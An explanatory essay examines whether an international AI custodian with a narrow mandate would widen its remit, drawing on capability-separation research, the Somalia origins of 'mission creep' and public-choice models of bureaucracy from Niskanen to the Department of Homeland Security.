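# Mission creep in security agencies created with narrow mandates

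## What mission creep is and what a narrow AI mandate would be

Mission creep is the step-by-step widening of an agency's work beyond its original mandate, with or without a new law. A mandate is the set of tasks, powers, targets and purposes that a law or founding document gives an agency. It is an open question in AI governance whether a body created by governments to control only the most dangerous AI capabilities would stay that narrow.

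An AI custodian with a narrow mandate would have exclusive control over the most dangerous capabilities and no authority over the rest. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes something close to this. An international project would have a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens, and companies could do everything else. One argument for this narrowness is that a ban on all frontier work outside one project would also hold back AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or helps rivals find agreements, which could help governments cope with dangerous AI. Forethought also argues that industry would accept the arrangement more readily if companies could still do profitable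 cutting-edge research, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they already enjoyed many of the benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a broader monopoly that covers all advanced AI development.

### Isolating the capabilities, and stopping there

A narrow custodian depends on separability, meaning that developers can isolate dangerous AI capabilities from harmless ones. Engineers have made some progress on this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with small add-on modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The virology module always learned from training text about viruses, while the shared part of the network did so only some of the time. Switching off that module reduced the model's skill in virology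 and left its general skill nearly intact. This worked almost as well as training a separate model on data without the virology, and it produced five differently equipped versions for the cost of one training run.

The removal is only partial. In one test, the team labelled only half of the training text by field. The stripped model then did about as well on the removed fields as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The team suspects that, at this small scale, much of what remains is general command of language. The largest models had 5 billion parameters, far below frontier size. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a related paper, gets a version with dual-use capabilities and a version without them from a single training run, but its models were also small, which ruled out direct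 tests of dangerous capabilities.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses harder cases, in which useful science and catastrophic hazards are "deeply intertwined", so removing the hazard also damages the science. Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

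Even if engineers can draw a clean line between capabilities to mark where the custodian's authority ends, the custodian, or the governments behind it, could still move that line later. Judging whether they would requires evidence about how institutions behave.

The two questions are related. Forethought lists, as a risk of its own plan, that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model (train it a little further) into a prohibited one. A custodian facing that risk would have a defensible reason to ask for authority over permitted models as well. It is still worth assuming that the two kinds of model can be fully separated, because if a mandate would widen even then, better engineering cannot fix the problem.

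### From Somalia to the agencies

The phrase "mission creep" comes from the American and United Nations intervention in Somalia. President George H. W. Bush sent troops in late 1992 to protect aid deliveries, which he described as a "limited objective", according to *Mission Creep* (2025), a history of the pattern on Military.com. The earliest citation in *mission creep*, an entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, dates from 1993. It describes the operation "unofficially" widening to rebuilding houses, digging wells and creating police forces, and attributes the phrase to officials.

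In June of that year fighters loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed Pakistani peacekeepers. The UN Security Council called for the capture of those responsible, and the troops went after Aidid. Eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu that October. A diplomat remembered "one mission sliding into another" in recollections published by ADST, an American oral-history archive.

The term "mission creep" was used for two different things in Somalia. Soldiers gradually took up digging wells informally, while the hunt for Aidid followed a UN Security Council decision.

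The label was contested almost at once. American troops went into Haiti in 1994 after Washington said they would stay out of day-to-day policing, but within about a day officials were changing course. The Los Angeles Times, in *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994), asked whether this was Somalia again, while the Pentagon maintained that the police role was essential to success. Adam Siegel's 1998 study of mission creep, as summarised in The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*, uses the term "task accretion" for taking on tasks that the initial objective turns out to require, which is what the Pentagon was describing. Siegel distinguished this from "mission shift". The distinction is hard to apply to agencies, since almost any agency can argue that its added work serves its original purpose.

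Writers extended the phrase to civilian bodies, usually as a complaint. Paragon Health Institute's *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from an American policy institute, applies it to agencies whose regulatory activities grow far beyond their charter, and lists unjustified acquisition of power among the results. The economist Jean Tirole uses a more neutral term, "mission expansion", in *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), which discusses competition authorities and central banks that take up social or environmental goals. He says the goals may be desirable, and sees the danger in lost accountability and conflict between institutions. The neutral sense is more useful for comparing cases because it also covers expansions that are wise, lawful and popular.

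### Types and routes

A mandate can widen in four ways:

- The agency takes on new subject matter, as when a tax collector starts to pay out benefits.
- It gains new powers over its old subject, such as authority to fine where it could once only advise.
- It applies the powers it has to new people or firms.
- It puts information that it already holds to new purposes.

Reuse of information is easy to miss because it requires no new inspections. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) uses that term for a change in what a data-processing system properly does that transforms the system without anyone quite noticing, and is open to dispute for that reason. Koops treats the term as a pejorative that calls for a debate about the change. An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further and describes such repurposing as the normal way algorithmic systems operate. American fusion centres are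 one example. The government set them up after the attacks of September 2001 to share information about terrorism, and critics object that they also share information about other crimes. To police large training runs, an AI custodian would have to know who owns the chips and what each company is building, and a trade ministry or an intelligence service would find uses for both.

Any of these changes can happen in three ways. One is that the agency reinterprets the law it already has. Central banks have unusual room to do this. A contribution to Just Money's *A Symposium on Central Banks & the Climate Crisis* observes that independent central bankers have the formal authority and expertise to interpret their own mandates, while politicians have little incentive to learn about an institution they have no say over.

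A legislature may also expand an agency's mission by amending the law. Government Executive (2011), a magazine for American federal managers, reported an objection by Nina Olson, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests from inside the Internal Revenue Service. Olson wrote that Congress increasingly used the service to administer benefits, including stimulus payments and parts of the health care reform, and that this work strained the agency's resources and went well beyond its mission statement.

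A mandate's reach can also change while its wording stays the same. Some AI rules apply only above a threshold of computation used in training. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold. But better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so dangerous models may fall below it. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful work) deals with this by letting the new agency set the threshold, so the agency itself decides how the rules respond to such changes.

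### Judging a case

A fairer way to measure mission creep is to use the agency's founding text as the baseline. Accounts of creep tend to start from whatever point makes the growth look largest. The researcher lists the tasks, powers, targets and uses of information in the founding text, then records every later expansion or contraction by type, route and initiator, meaning whoever first pressed for it. Growth in budget or staff does not count by itself, since an agency can grow by doing more of what its founders asked.

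A hypothetical Dam Safety Office has a founding law that lets it inspect dams taller than 30 metres, order repairs, and collect engineering plans from owners in order to prevent collapses.

| Year | Change | Type | Route | Initiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The office decides that "dam" includes the banks around mine-waste ponds | New subject matter | Reinterpretation | The office |
| 6 | After a collapse, parliament lets the office close unsafe dams | New power | Amendment | Parliament |
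| 9 | Drought leads many owners to raise old dams above 30 metres | New firms covered | Changed world | None |
| 11 | The office agrees that the law allows it to share its plans with the tax authority, for valuing property | New purpose for information | Reinterpretation | The tax authority |
| 14 | Parliament moves mine-waste banks to the mining regulator | Contraction (subject matter) | Amendment | Mining companies |

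The mandate has widened overall, with four expansions and one contraction. The office itself started only one of the four expansions, which parliament later reversed, so empire-building by the office does not explain most of the growth. The year 11 entry shows why route and initiator need separate columns, since the office reinterpreted its mandate at someone else's request. The tally gives every change equal weight, although the power to close a dam probably matters more than the other changes put together.

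*Decorating the “Christmas Tree”* (Oksamytna and Lundgren, 2021) applies this kind of coding to the mandates of nineteen UN peacekeeping missions launched between 1998 and 2014. It compares, task by task, what the UN Secretariat recommended with what the Security Council adopted, to find out which of the two drove the growth of mandates. Mandates once fitted into a paragraph, as in Cyprus, and can now run to fourteen pages, as in the Central African Republic. The Council adopted 212 of the 238 recommended tasks and added 24 of its own. It accepted 20 of the 26 recommended tasks that no earlier mandate had contained, a lower rate than for familiar tasks, and about seven of its own additions were also new. So the Council accepted expansion but seems to have preferred to choose its direction.

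The study covers only each mission's first mandate, because later reports were less specific about tasks. It therefore measures growth from one mission to the next, but reveals little about how a single mission changed over its life. *What is in a mandate* (Hellmuller and colleagues, 2023) later introduced another dataset of UN peace mission mandates.

The well-known cases of mission creep are well known because the mandates widened. They can show how widening happens, in what order and at whose request, but not how often. If ten agencies in a hundred outgrow their mandates and historians write up only those ten, a reader of the histories will find widening everywhere and learn nothing about the other ninety. No coding scheme can correct for this selection of cases. Oksamytna and Lundgren reduce the problem within their own field by including every mission that met set criteria, but nobody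 has a comparable list of all agencies with narrow mandates.

### Principals and agents

Political scientists usually discuss who initiates a change in terms of principals and agents. The principal is the body that delegates a task, such as a legislature, a president or a group of states, and the agent is the agency that carries it out. Delegation is difficult because the agent often knows more about the work than the principal does and may want different things. A summary of bureaucratic politics from Auburn University describes the usual suspicion that each bureau seeks a bigger budget, more staff and more discretion, and that lobbying for a wider mandate is often the easiest way to get them.

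Peacekeeping officials want missions that can succeed, since they will be the first to take the blame for failure, so they may not welcome every new task as simple principal-agent models predict. Oksamytna and Lundgren found the UN Secretariat more cautious than the Security Council about tasks that might require force, such as protecting civilians, but readier to propose long-term peacebuilding. The Council was warier of peacebuilding because its members pay the bills. These preferences are hard to identify because a secretariat may limit its proposals to what it expects its principals to accept. An agent that seems obedient may therefore have only anticipated its principals' wishes, and the official initiator of a change may not be the real one.

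Explanations of mission creep differ mainly over who initiates it. One view is that agencies enlarge their own mandates because a wider remit gives officials more resources and freedom to act. Another is that politicians initiate it by giving agencies new work, often because a real threat has appeared. A third view, opposed to both, is that many narrow mandates stay narrow and that the exceptions have drawn most of the attention.

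## The view that agencies enlarge their own mandates

Economists who think that agencies enlarge their own mandates assume that officials act at least partly in their own interest. The political scientist David Weimer recalls in an obituary of the economist William Niskanen that most welfare economists once assumed that governments intervened selflessly to correct market failures. Niskanen and Anthony Downs were among the public-choice writers who dropped that assumption. Niskanen, who had worked as a defence analyst before he turned to theory, named the Department of Defense as an example of a "pure" government bureau.

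### Niskanen's model

Niskanen (1968) assumes in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. He argues that salary, reputation, power, patronage and the ability to change things all grow with the budget, so the assumption should fit public-spirited officials as well as selfish ones. He expanded the argument into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, in 1971.

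A bureau also sells its output differently from a shop, whose customers can buy fewer units if they dislike the price. It offers its sponsor (the principal that pays, usually a legislature) a whole year's output for a whole year's budget, and the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer. The bureau knows what the output costs and how much the sponsor would pay for it, while the sponsor knows only how much it would pay.

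Suppose an agency inspects laboratories, and Q inspections a year are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature. The first inspection is worth 99, and each further one is worth 2 less than the one before. Each inspection costs 60, so the total cost is 60Q.

The legislature's surplus is largest when one more inspection is worth exactly what it costs. An extra inspection is worth 100 − 2Q, which equals its cost of 60 when Q is 20. Those 20 inspections are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves a surplus of 400.

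The agency instead offers 40 inspections for 2,400. They are worth 2,400, so the legislature has no reason to refuse if the alternative is no inspections. They also cost 2,400, so the agency can keep its promise. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency carries out each inspection as cheaply as possible. But the surplus has fallen from 400 to zero, because the last 20 inspections cost 1,200 and are worth only 800.

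With values and costs of this shape, the bureau produces twice the efficient output unless additional output becomes worthless before that point. If an inspection cost only 30, the efficient number would be 35. The agency would stop at 50, because a fifty-first inspection would have no value to the legislature. The agency would then collect 2,500 for work that costs 1,500. Niskanen calls the extra 1,000 "fat" and does not expect the bureau to help find it.

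In the model, the agency also gains by advertising. Suppose it persuades the legislature that inspections are worth 110Q − Q². At a cost of 60 each, the efficient number rises from 20 to 25, while the number the agency can obtain rises from 40 to 50 and its budget from 2,400 to 3,000. A 10% increase in the value of the first inspection therefore raises the budget by 25%. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion for this reason, including appeals to a military "requirement" that the country must meet regardless of cost.

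He expected their suppliers to help. In his numerical example, a bureau's purchases raise the prices of what it buys, and suppliers gain 3,472 from the bureau, compared with 1,250 from a competitive industry facing the same demand.

### From more output to a wider mandate

None of this is mission creep yet, because the agency is only doing more of what its founders asked for. In the model, the agency takes on a new kind of work only if the sponsor would pay for it, the agency has a legal way to do it, and officials would gain more from it than they would lose in fighting whoever does it now.

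In the model, an agency has a motive to enlarge its mandate. Once more inspections are worth nothing, it cannot raise its budget by doing more of them. It has to raise the value that the legislature puts on its work, or find different work. An agency with a narrow mandate may well reach that point early, because it has less to do.

A wider mandate can also let an agency use the surplus from one service to expand another. Suppose the agency could add a second service that the legislature also values at 100Q − Q² and that costs 30 a unit. A separate agency would supply 50 units of it and have 1,000 left over. An agency that ran both services could use 500 of that to cover the loss from raising its laboratory inspections from 40 to 50. Its total budget would be 5,000, against 4,900 for two separate agencies, and it would still have 500 left over. This works only if the legislature pays one sum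 for both services. In his 1968 article, Niskanen left bureaus with several products for later work.

Niskanen's proposed remedy makes it awkward to use his model to defend narrow mandates. He thought the trouble came from monopoly, and he wanted legislatures to encourage bureaus to produce what other bureaus already produced. He complained that merging overlapping agencies and barring agencies from offering anything new reduced competition. He was warning against agencies with exclusive control over one thing, and he would have widened neighbouring agencies' mandates to overlap with theirs.

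In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), a summary of the theory he later published as *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs writes that each bureau tries to stake out, defend and expand a "territory" of policy. The borders are never settled, because what one bureau does affects the work of others. Fighting over territory can be a rational attempt to stop other people's uncoordinated decisions from upsetting the bureau's work, though it may look like vanity. An agency with this motive expands to control its surroundings, and it might do so even if the new territory brought no money.

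Downs divides officials into five types, and they would not all push in the same direction:

- Climbers want power, income and prestige, and can get them by enlarging the posts they hold.
- Conservers want security and convenience, and oppose change because it might cost them what they have.
- Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, as Billy Mitchell was to military aircraft.
- Advocates are loyal to a whole organisation and take its side against outsiders.
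- Statesmen are loyal to society at large, though they enjoy influence too.

In *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, Kling draws on his time at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac and describes climbers as alert for opportunities and conservers as alert for threats to stability. An agency full of conservers should therefore be hard to enlarge. Zealots seem more likely to want new powers over their old subject than new subjects, which would dilute the cause.

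Downs expects bureaus to write more rules, resist change more, and widen the scope of their functions as they age. But he also notes that bureaus wanting to avoid territorial battles may settle for policies that are too narrow. The 1964 summary presents all of these as hypotheses, without data, and does not show which tendency is usually stronger.

### What is different about security agencies

The legislature in the worked example can at least count inspections. A legislature that funds a counter-terrorism agency wants to prevent attacks, and nobody can count prevented attacks. A year without attacks may mean that the agency is good at its job or that nobody was planning one. Legislators therefore tend to fund what they can see, such as site visits, or to rely on the agency's own account of the danger.

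Security agencies have a stake in the threat assessments they give legislatures. Stockfisch, in a RAND Corporation report on American defence management, argued that managers would not get better information until they recognised how its quality depends on the incentives of the institutions that produce it. In Niskanen's model, only the bureau knows its costs, while the sponsor knows what the service is worth. A security agency has an information advantage on both, because the legislature relies partly on the agency's threat assessments to judge what protection is worth. Outside experts could correct a biased assessment, but they often lack the clearance to see the evidence.

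An essay from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) applies this view to the agencies in the news because of Edward Snowden's disclosures. It accuses agencies of exaggerating cyber threats to gain power and money, and cites the airport security agency's attempts to extend its role into other areas of American life. It also describes secrecy as a reflex of all bureaucracies, and says freedom-of-information law has partly overcome it in civilian agencies but has had little effect in national security ones. The essay is advocacy, and all its examples are of agencies that sought larger roles, so they cannot show how common such attempts are.

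Officials at a security agency may favour a wider remit even if they care nothing for money or power. Suppose that blame for a missed attack is 100 times as bad for the responsible official as complaints about a needless inspection, and that inspecting a dangerous site always prevents the attack. If p is the probability that a site is dangerous, and the complaints count as 1 unit of harm, the official's average harm is 100p from skipping the site and 1 − p from inspecting it. Inspecting is better for the official whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, so whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%.

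The public may see the same sites differently, because a needless inspection can harm a firm and its customers far more than it harms the official. If that harm is a fifth of the harm of a missed attack, inspection is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 17%. At any site with a risk between 1% and 17%, the official wants an inspection that the public would be better off without. Many such sites probably lie just outside a narrow mandate, where the founders thought the danger was low but not zero.

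The calculation assumes that the official takes the blame. If the law keeps the agency away from a site, the official can cite the law after an attack, and the blame might fall from 100 to 0.5. Inspecting would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above two thirds. A narrow mandate therefore protects officials, which fits the caution that Oksamytna and Lundgren found in the UN Secretariat about tasks that might require force. So lopsided blame widens a mandate mainly where the public expects an agency to prevent harms outside its legal mandate.

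### Sponsors that bargain and officials who prefer slack

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that the sponsor in Niskanen's model is irrationally passive. It tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of output, then lets the bureau choose the level. Real legislatures make the final budget decisions themselves.

Niskanen argues in his 1971 book that legislators who want a lot of a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the full legislature then votes yes or no on whatever the committee proposes. Miller and Moe reply that studies of budgeting describe the appropriations committees as frugal. They add that if eager committees do cause the excess, the fault lies with how the legislature organises itself.

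Their own model keeps the budget-maximising official but lets the committee pay a flat price per unit. In the laboratory example, suppose the committee first reveals how many inspections it would order at each price. The agency would like to charge 50 each, because the committee would then order 25 and the budget would be as large as possible. But an inspection costs 60, so the agency has to charge 60, and the committee orders 20. Now suppose the committee hides its demand, and the agency must first state how many inspections it could supply at each price. The agency does best by revealing its true cost, because at any price it wants to promise as many inspections as the money will cover. The committee again orders 20. Output is half that in Niskanen's version, although the agency's costs and motives are the same.

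The order of play matters when inspections cost only 30 each. If the committee reveals its demand, the agency asks for 50 each, delivers 25 inspections instead of the efficient 35, and keeps 500 in fat. A budget-maximising agency can therefore leave government too small. If the committee hides its demand, it gets 35 inspections. *The sponsor strikes back*, which also models the bargaining, likewise concludes that a sponsor can recover surplus by understating its demand or by publicly binding itself to a lower one. It also allows for sponsors who want large programmes for their own reasons, which would add to the overproduction.

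Other critics question what officials want. In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, Friedman imagines two officials. Abe has $10 million and must spend all but $100,000 of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, so Friedman concludes that officials should care about slack, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of the work, because they can use that money for their own purposes.

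Niskanen had come to a similar view by 1975. According to Weimer, he was troubled that the bureaus in his model most commonly produced too much but wasted nothing. He drew on a 1974 critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger to revise the model so that officials value both output and slack. Civil service rules stop them from taking slack as income, so they take it as perks and an easier life, and hide it from the sponsor. In 1991 he also accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's output, and said that he had been a zealot for efficiency.

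In the laboratory example, an official who wants only slack and can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would choose 20 inspections. The budget would be 1,600 and the cost 1,200, so the bureau would keep the whole surplus of 400. Output would be efficient, but the public would gain nothing from it.

| Assumption | Inspections if each costs 60 | Inspections if each costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient number | 20 | 35 |
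| Budget-maximising bureau, passive sponsor (Niskanen) | 40 | 50 |
| Budget-maximising bureau, sponsor reveals its demand (Miller and Moe) | 20 | 25 |
| Budget-maximising bureau, sponsor hides its demand (Miller and Moe) | 20 | 35 |
| Slack-maximising bureau, passive sponsor (Friedman) | 20 | 35 |

The prediction of double output therefore holds only if the sponsor is passive and the official wants a larger budget more than slack. An official who prefers slack would turn down new duties unless the funding exceeded what those duties required.

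The bargaining objection is weaker for security agencies than for most others, because a flat price needs a unit that both sides can count, and there is no such unit for foiled plots. Miller and Moe cite the Harrier aircraft, which cost $4.6 million each and which a congressional committee could order in any number.

An agency's ability to enlarge its own mandate also depends on how the mandate widens. When an agency needs an amendment, the legislature can keep the mandate as it is by refusing, even if it knows nothing about costs. When the agency reinterprets existing law, the wider mandate stands unless somebody acts to reverse it. The assumption that the legislature is a passive sponsor describes annual budgeting poorly, but it is fairly accurate when the legislature has not noticed a reinterpretation or lacks the votes to undo it.

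### Testing the motive

Evidence on the growth of government is only loosely connected to what officials want. *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet 1991) cites a 1977 estimate by Thomas Borcherding, who regressed the growth of government on income, wealth and population and found that public demand accounted for only about half of it. Self-interested officials may explain part of the other half, but so may politicians, suppliers and rising costs, and the regression cannot separate their effects.

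Kiewiet's chapter appeared in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion. The collection includes studies of how public employees vote, what they think about policy, how their unions affect spending and how they fare under conservative governments. Weimer cites Kiewiet's chapter as the summary of two decades of tests and calls the record mixed. One difficulty, he explains, is that any test must assume how closely the sponsor supervises the bureau. A flat budget could mean that officials did not want more, or that they asked and the legislature refused.

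Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) compared the spending priorities of members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career rank of the American federal government, with those of the public. The executives preferred less spending than the public in most broad categories, even on matters within their own departments. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that senior officials generally want bigger budgets. It is weaker evidence about what they do, since an official may favour restraint in a survey and still fight for the department's share in a budget round. Officials who prefer lower spending also do not necessarily want a narrower remit. James Q. Wilson's rival claim, that agencies care more about autonomy than about growth, would fit the result too.

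Total staff numbers also fall at times. The British civil service shrank to 384,000 posts under the coalition and Conservative governments, then grew to 520,440 by September 2025, according to City AM's opinion piece *Starmer promised to 'rewire the state'*. Officials presumably wanted much the same things throughout, so their wishes cannot explain why the service shrank and then grew.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a different account of the motive, which he called bureau-shaping. In his view, senior officials care most about interesting, high-status work close to ministers. They will accept smaller budgets and hand routine administration to other bodies if this leaves them with a small office that advises on policy. An agency run by such people would change its mandate selectively, trying to take on threat assessment and strategy while shedding work such as processing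 licences.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's argument on the Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved much of the British government's executive work into separate agencies. They drew on interviews with 77 senior officials from four departments, 51 of them retired. If Dunleavy was right, senior officials should have preferred policy to management, encouraged the reforms and ended up with less managing to do. The interviews suggested that politicians had played the major part in creating the agencies and that senior officials had since become more involved in management. Some of them liked managing, and officials well below the top did most of the detailed policy work.

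The sample was small and tilted towards the highest ranks, though those are the people the theory describes. Some rational-choice theorists distrust interviews altogether, and Milton Friedman compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. Marsh and colleagues reject that argument because interviews can reveal what officials preferred and how they judged their situation. Officials may still prefer to remember a reform as the minister's idea. The study nevertheless counts against Dunleavy's explanation of this reform, but it does not show whether officials elsewhere shape their agencies as he described.

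### How much of the view holds up

Budget maximisation is a poor general account of what officials want. Niskanen gave it up as the sole motive within a few years, and the executives Dolan studied did not share it. The claim that bureaus produce up to twice the efficient output also fails, because small changes to the model's bargaining assumptions remove or reverse the effect.

The claim that an agency knows more than its sponsor has withstood criticism much better. Niskanen's critics dispute how an agency would use its private knowledge of costs, but Miller and Moe's models assume it has that knowledge, and slack could not last without it. A security agency also knows more than its sponsor about the size of the threat, and the sponsor has fewer ways to check.

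The territorial motive that Downs described has been tested less. Studies of budgets, votes and attitudes to spending provide little evidence about which subjects an agency covers, whom it can inspect or what it does with its files. A budget is an especially poor measure for a regulator, because most of the cost of a new rule falls on the firms that must obey it. An agency could double the number of companies under its authority without spending more, and a test of budget maximisation would not detect the expansion.

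The view that an agency enlarged its own mandate is therefore most plausible when the agency can act by reinterpreting its law, outsiders cannot assess the danger it is acting on, and the public will blame it for harm that the law made others responsible for preventing. Few agencies can expand far by reinterpretation alone. They need legislators to grant new powers or money, and those legislators may have wanted the expansion before any official asked for it.

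## The view that politicians enlarge mandates, often in response to real threats

On this view, an agency that seems to have outgrown its mandate is usually doing what someone in Congress or the White House wanted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American business practices, is a good test because in the late 1970s it was reputed to be out of control. It was suing oil producers and cereal makers, investigating undertakers and opticians, and trying to restrict television advertising to children. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the advertising rules and curbed the commission's powers.

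In 1982 Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that Congress had encouraged most of this. Three consumer activists on the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had held hearings on subjects the commission later took up, and as late as 1977 Congress was scolding the commission for moving too slowly. The FTC's new chairman that year, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the parent committee and had written much of the legislation he now enforced.

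Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' support for consumer activism by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group. These ratings predicted 82% of individual votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, a new subcommittee was reversing its predecessor's policy in the 1979 hearings.

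*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) is the fuller report of a study of the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. The paper argues that legislators secure this obedience through budgets, a say in appointments and informal contact between staff, and keep hearings as a punishment for agencies that stray. Hearings should therefore be rare when control works well, but they would also be rare if legislators were not monitoring the agency, so counting them cannot show whether Congress is in control.

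The correlation may have arisen because the subcommittee and the commission were both following the consumer movement, and the estimates stop before the confrontation they are meant to explain. They also concern the mix of cases, not the limits of the mandate. The most important change to the mandate was the power to write general consumer rules, which the FTC had claimed and an appeals court had upheld before Congress confirmed it in 1975. The political scientist Terry Moe, who co-wrote the objection to Niskanen's assumption of a passive sponsor, complained in 1987 that research of this kind neglected presidents and the agency's influence on legislators.

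### Controls set in advance

Legislators who dislike what an agency has done can pass a new law, but it may not restore the old bargain. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast showed why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), and a simplified version of their model applies to mandates. Suppose a mandate's breadth runs from 0 to 100. The House wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own number. A new law needs the approval of all three, and they agree on 45.

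If the agency stretches its mandate to 60, the House and Senate want to return it to 45, but the president prefers 60 to 45 and vetoes the change. If the agency goes as far as 80, all three want to narrow the mandate, but the president will accept nothing below 60, which is as far from the president's ideal of 70 as 80 is. The correction therefore leaves the mandate at least 15 points wider than the original deal. An agency that shrank its mandate to 35 would be equally safe from correction, because the House would block any attempt to restore it. The model explains why a change lasts, but not why most changes would be expansions.

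McCubbins and colleagues conclude that politicians need controls that work before the agency acts. A law can specify who bears the burden of proof, whom the agency must hear and who can stop a decision. In 1977, for example, Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency keep a fuller written record and explain the basis of its rules more clearly. Legislators can also rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from the groups that a law was supposed to benefit, instead of paying staff to monitor the agency.

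Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from the people affected, works badly for secret agencies because people under secret surveillance usually do not know when an agency has overstepped. Procedural controls can fall short even in open government. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s eroded Congress's procedural control. One of them, *Chevron*, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled it in 2024, which should make it harder for agencies to widen their mandates by reinterpretation.

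Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) gives more weight to a new agency's opponents. The groups that win the agency know that their opponents may one day run it, so they restrict it with detailed rules. Opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for structures that will hamper the agency. Presidents want an agency they can direct. Few of those involved are trying to design an agency that works well. A narrow mandate may therefore reflect the concessions opponents could win when the law passed, and it becomes vulnerable once they lose their leverage.

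### Why an existing agency gets the new problem

To create a new agency, Congress has to pass a statute, provide a budget and a headquarters, and settle which committee will oversee it. Politicians can assign a new problem to an existing agency with one paragraph in a bill, and then claim to have acted. If they provide no extra money, the agency has to take resources from its older work, where few voters will notice. This was part of Nina Olson's complaint about the benefits that Congress asked the tax service to administer.

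Legislators sometimes intend that damage. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) describes how legislators hostile to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms pressed it to investigate more gun crimes without giving it matching resources. Between 1973 and 1994 the number of licensed gun dealers rose from about 152,000 to 251,000, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. The inspection rate fell from 54.7% of dealers in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998.

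### Crises and the ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs attributes the growth of American government mainly to emergencies. He describes a ratchet effect, in which powers grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. The public demands action, and politicians grant powers they would refuse in normal times. When the danger passes, they repeal many of the measures, but people have become used to a larger government, and the officials and firms that benefit from the remaining powers defend them.

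Higgs draws his evidence chiefly from the two world wars and the Depression. The federal government took over the railways in the First World War and returned them in 1920, under tighter regulation than before. Franklin Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law from 1917, to close the banks in peacetime in 1933. The government began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 and still does. Higgs also describes the severe depression of the 1890s, which did not expand the government's role because Grover Cleveland's administration believed in limited government and largely refused to intervene. So a crisis widens mandates only where enough people already think that government should respond to it.

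Higgs's account is good evidence that emergency powers can outlast emergencies, but weaker evidence of how much of modern government they explain. Wartime rationing and most price controls did end. Tax withholding might have arrived without a war, since it makes taxes much easier to collect. A history of a few large episodes cannot show what would have happened otherwise. In Higgs's account, politicians start the expansion and agencies help to keep it, so they share responsibility.

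### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush put Tom Ridge in charge of a homeland security office inside the White House. Several members of Congress wanted a full department, whose head would have to answer to them. The administration resisted. The Wilson Center quotes the budget director, Mitch Daniels, warning that Congress would run the war on terrorism "by a committee of 535 people". In June 2002 Bush reversed his position and proposed a department larger than any Congress had been considering. It eventually absorbed 22 agencies.

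Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis in Bureaucracy* that Bush backed the reorganisation partly to avoid losing a major legislative battle, but mainly because it served domestic goals unrelated to terrorism. The administration gave many agencies new security duties without new budgets, so they had to take resources from their existing tasks, many of which were regulatory. Openly cutting environmental enforcement, for example, would have provoked a fight.

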